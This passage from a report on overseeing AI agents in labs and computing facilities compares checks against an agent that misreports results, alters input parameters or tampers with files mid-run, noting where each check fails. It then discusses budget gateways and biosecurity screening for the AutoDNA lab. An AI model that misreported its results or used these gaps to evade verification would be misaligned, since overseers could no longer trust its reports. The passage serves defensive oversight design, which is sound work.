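Running a simulation again often fails to reveal tampering. If the agent altered an input file, the second run will use the same altered file and its results will match the first. If somebody tampered with the simulation while it was running, a second run may well give different results, but so can two runs that nobody tampered with. Parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the last digits, and those differences grow in an unstable system such as a turbulent fluid.

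Metere recommends that facilities fix the inputs themselves, run the job under an account the agent can't use, recompute each result from the program's own output, and independently verify any number used in a decision. These precautions catch or prevent different errors.

| Problem | Run again with the same inputs | Recompute from the raw output | Compare inputs with an approved copy | Run under a separate account |
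|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreports a result | Usually catches it | Catches it | No help | No help |
| The agent changes a parameter before the run | No help | Only if the output records the parameter and somebody checks it | Catches it | Prevents it if the agent can't edit the inputs |
| The agent alters a file during the run | Unreliable | No help | May miss it | Prevents it |

If a simulation's analysis takes only seconds, recomputing it is easy. The recomputation must use code that the agent didn't write or edit, or it may repeat the agent's mistakes. For the chromatography agent, a fixed script could calculate the size of each peak from the raw data and compare it with the value in the agent's table.

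Laboratory experiments are harder to check this way. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups. If someone swaps two vials, the conclusion can be wrong even if the raw data and the calculation are flawless. Including a sample with a known answer in each batch would reveal drift and some contamination, but only a new measurement of correctly labeled samples would reveal the swap.

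Sometimes outsiders find the problem. Researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after other researchers questioned its findings. They could question them because the work was public. Outsiders can't scrutinize a result that stays inside a company or a weapons laboratory, so those places have more reason to pay for independent checks.

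### Small uses of a shared resource

Limits on individual agents may not protect something that many agents share. If *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>*n*</sub> are the amounts that *n* agents use and *C* is what the resource can supply, the facility needs

***u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *C***

Agents can each stay within their own limits while their total exceeds *C*. Fifty agents that each query the scheduler every five minutes together send it one query every six seconds. Twenty campaigns the size of the alloy simulations could use 24,000 node-hours, more than a typical discretionary project on Frontier receives.

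The facility therefore has to count total use at the point where all the requests arrive. Metere's gate counts each job's node-hours in a ledger before the job starts, without counting the steps inside it twice, but only a limit in the scheduler also covers jobs that people submit by hand. The facility also needs individual limits, or one faulty agent could use up everybody's share.

An attacker may also try to make an agent waste resources. As a defense, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes giving each step of a task a budget that the agent can use only once. A gateway outside the agent enforces the budget, and the host program certifies progress, so the agent can't get a larger budget by claiming progress itself. The tests include artificial timeouts that can trap an agent in a loop of retries. The tasks are simulated customer-service work, so the results don't show how the method would work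 with long jobs on a cluster.

Stopping abruptly at a limit can cause waste of its own. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that if an agent runs out of budget without saving what it learned, the next run starts from the same place with the same budget, and a long task may never finish. Granting extra time for a summary would mean that the limit was not really a limit. The paper instead divides the total *W* into a part for work and a reserve *r* for winding down:

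**(*W* − *r*) + *r* = *W***

The chromatography agent needs to reserve enough solvent for the final wash, which removes salt from the column. If it has 500 milliliters and the wash takes 50, it should stop injecting samples once it has used 450. A rule that limited only total solvent use would let it use the last of the solvent on a measurement and leave the salt in the column.

### Safe steps and a hazardous product

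In a chemistry or biology laboratory, equipment can carry out every step safely and still make something dangerous. The checks on the Toronto campaign, for instance, covered wells, methods and injections but not the hazards of a new reaction.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows how hard it would be to find such a hazard by examining individual operations. Its agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early account of the system, describes how they search the literature, plan a procedure, check which reagents are available, write code for the instruments and interpret the results. The code combines simple commands, such as one to set the temperature of a machine that heats samples and another to start it.

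The team published its work in *Nature* on November 4, 2026. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and recover it accurately, according to 江's (2026) *China Science Daily* report, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. A person could not usefully approve that many operations one by one. A command to set a temperature also looks the same whatever the experiment is for.

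AutoDNA tests its generated code in a simulation before running it. The simulation can catch errors such as a measurement scheduled before the sample is in the instrument, but it can't catch an experiment that nobody should do. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, quotes James Zou's commentary on the AutoDNA paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before they begin. Turner would add controls on who can use the laboratory and good records of who authorized each experiment.

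The demonstrations don't show that AutoDNA is dangerous. They involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. People built the laboratory, prepared its reagents, replenished supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the paper doesn't establish whether a novice could use such a system for dangerous work, or how much the system would help.

Scientists disagree about whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Turner reports that Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worries that the person who sets up an experiment can't keep track of it afterward. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and the ability to pause an experiment.

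AutoDNA is meant for people who aren't experts, and a user who can't plan an experiment probably can't judge its hazards either. Approval should therefore come from a biosafety specialist who sees the purpose, materials and intended product. Screening also has to consider earlier requests, since a series of harmless-looking experiments could have a hazardous result. That requires records that link each operation to a user and a request, even when the system combines several people's experiments to save time, as AutoDNA can.

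Nobody has yet shown that such screening works on a complete autonomous laboratory. Turner calls for tests in which agents can take real actions, to find out whether the screening identifies risky or prohibited experiments before they run. The tests should also measure how many legitimate experiments it stops, because requests will soon back up if a laboratory sends every one to a specialist.
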